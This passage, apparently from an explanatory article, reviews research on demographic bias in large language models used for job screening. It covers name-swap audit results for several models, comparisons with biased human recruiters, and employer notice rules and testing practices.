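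The New York City research also supports sending notices directly to the person affected. Connecticut's written notice, placed on the application form, would be easier to find than a link in a website's footer, though applicants may still ignore it. A notice that arrives with a rejection or a firing, as in Colorado and California, reaches people when they have a reason to read it. No study has yet tested whether these notices lead employers to correct more mistakes.

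### How biased are the models?

Much of the recent research tests large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, instead of the commercial hiring products built on them. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to decide whether applicants should get a phone interview. They used about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and created 24,024 pairs of applicants for the race test. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. A separate test compared men and women.

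The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, advanced white names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. None of the newer models significantly favored white names, and most favored Black names by a small amount. The largest gap was 3.01 points, in a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The results for four models show how much both gaps varied:

| Model | Race gap, percentage points | Gender gap, percentage points |
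|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

A preference for women or Black applicants is also discrimination, so an employer can't treat these results as a safe kind of bias. Whether the gap is large enough to look like disparate impact depends on what share of applicants the tool advances. If it advances 60% of one group and 57% of another, the impact ratio is 0.95. If it advances 8% and 5%, the gap is still three points, but the ratio is about 0.63, well below the 80% guideline.

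Other tests found much stronger bias against women and minority applicants. In a 2024 University of Washington study, three models ranked résumés. They favored white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11%. They never favored a Black man's name over a white man's. The models and the task were different, so the later results don't prove the earlier ones wrong.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether the wording of a job ad changes how six downloadable models score candidates. Assertive, achievement-focused language lowered women's scores, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no consistent difference and 1 means that every difference goes the same way. Language that subtly signals exclusion lowered nonwhite candidates' scores, and these effects were large and consistent (0.65 to 0.76).

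The experiment also showed that labels stating the candidate's race or gender caused most of the bias. Real résumés usually don't have such labels, which may be one reason Gao and colleagues found small gaps when they changed only the names, although the studies also used different models and prompts. An employer could reduce the risk by keeping demographic answers out of the model's input and rewriting job ads that use loaded language.

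*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that differences in how researchers build an audit can affect its result about as much as demographic bias does. Employers therefore have reason to be wary of a vendor that cites a single favorable test.

### Could software be fairer than people?

The best argument for AI screening is that human screening is already biased. Gao and colleagues modeled their test of AI models on a field experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Applicants with white names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often than equally qualified applicants with Black names. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap was slightly larger, but none of the newer models showed a significant gap in favor of white names.

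*Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a 2022 field study by Pisanelli that compared a simple language model with recruiters who screened CVs by hand. The automated screening reduced the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds.

Software is also easier to test than a recruiter. An employer can give a model 24,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the name, then change the model and run the test again. A recruiter would get tired and soon guess the purpose of the test.

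But the Danish recruiters did better than their software, which was trained partly on data from years when recruiters could still see names and photos. Hiding names and photos from recruiters may reduce bias without any AI. A biased model can also reject the same person at hundreds of companies, while a biased recruiter affects only one employer's applicants.

Name tests also miss many kinds of bias. Gao and colleagues gave both applicants in each pair the same age and work history, so their results don't show whether a tool marks down older people or parents with a gap in their résumé. They also tested general models with one short prompt, not the products that employers buy. Tests of general models can't settle claims about a specific product, such as the class-action claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao and colleagues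 report that a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face those claims.

A current model that has passed several good tests is probably fairer than the average large employer's recruiters, judging only by how each responds to applicants' names. That is a reason to allow AI screening, but not to trust a particular product without testing it on the employer's own applicants. Test results can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's models favored white names in 2023, slightly favored Black names in 2024 and showed no clear gap in 2026, so an employer whose vendor replaces the underlying model needs a new test, even if the last one is only a month old.
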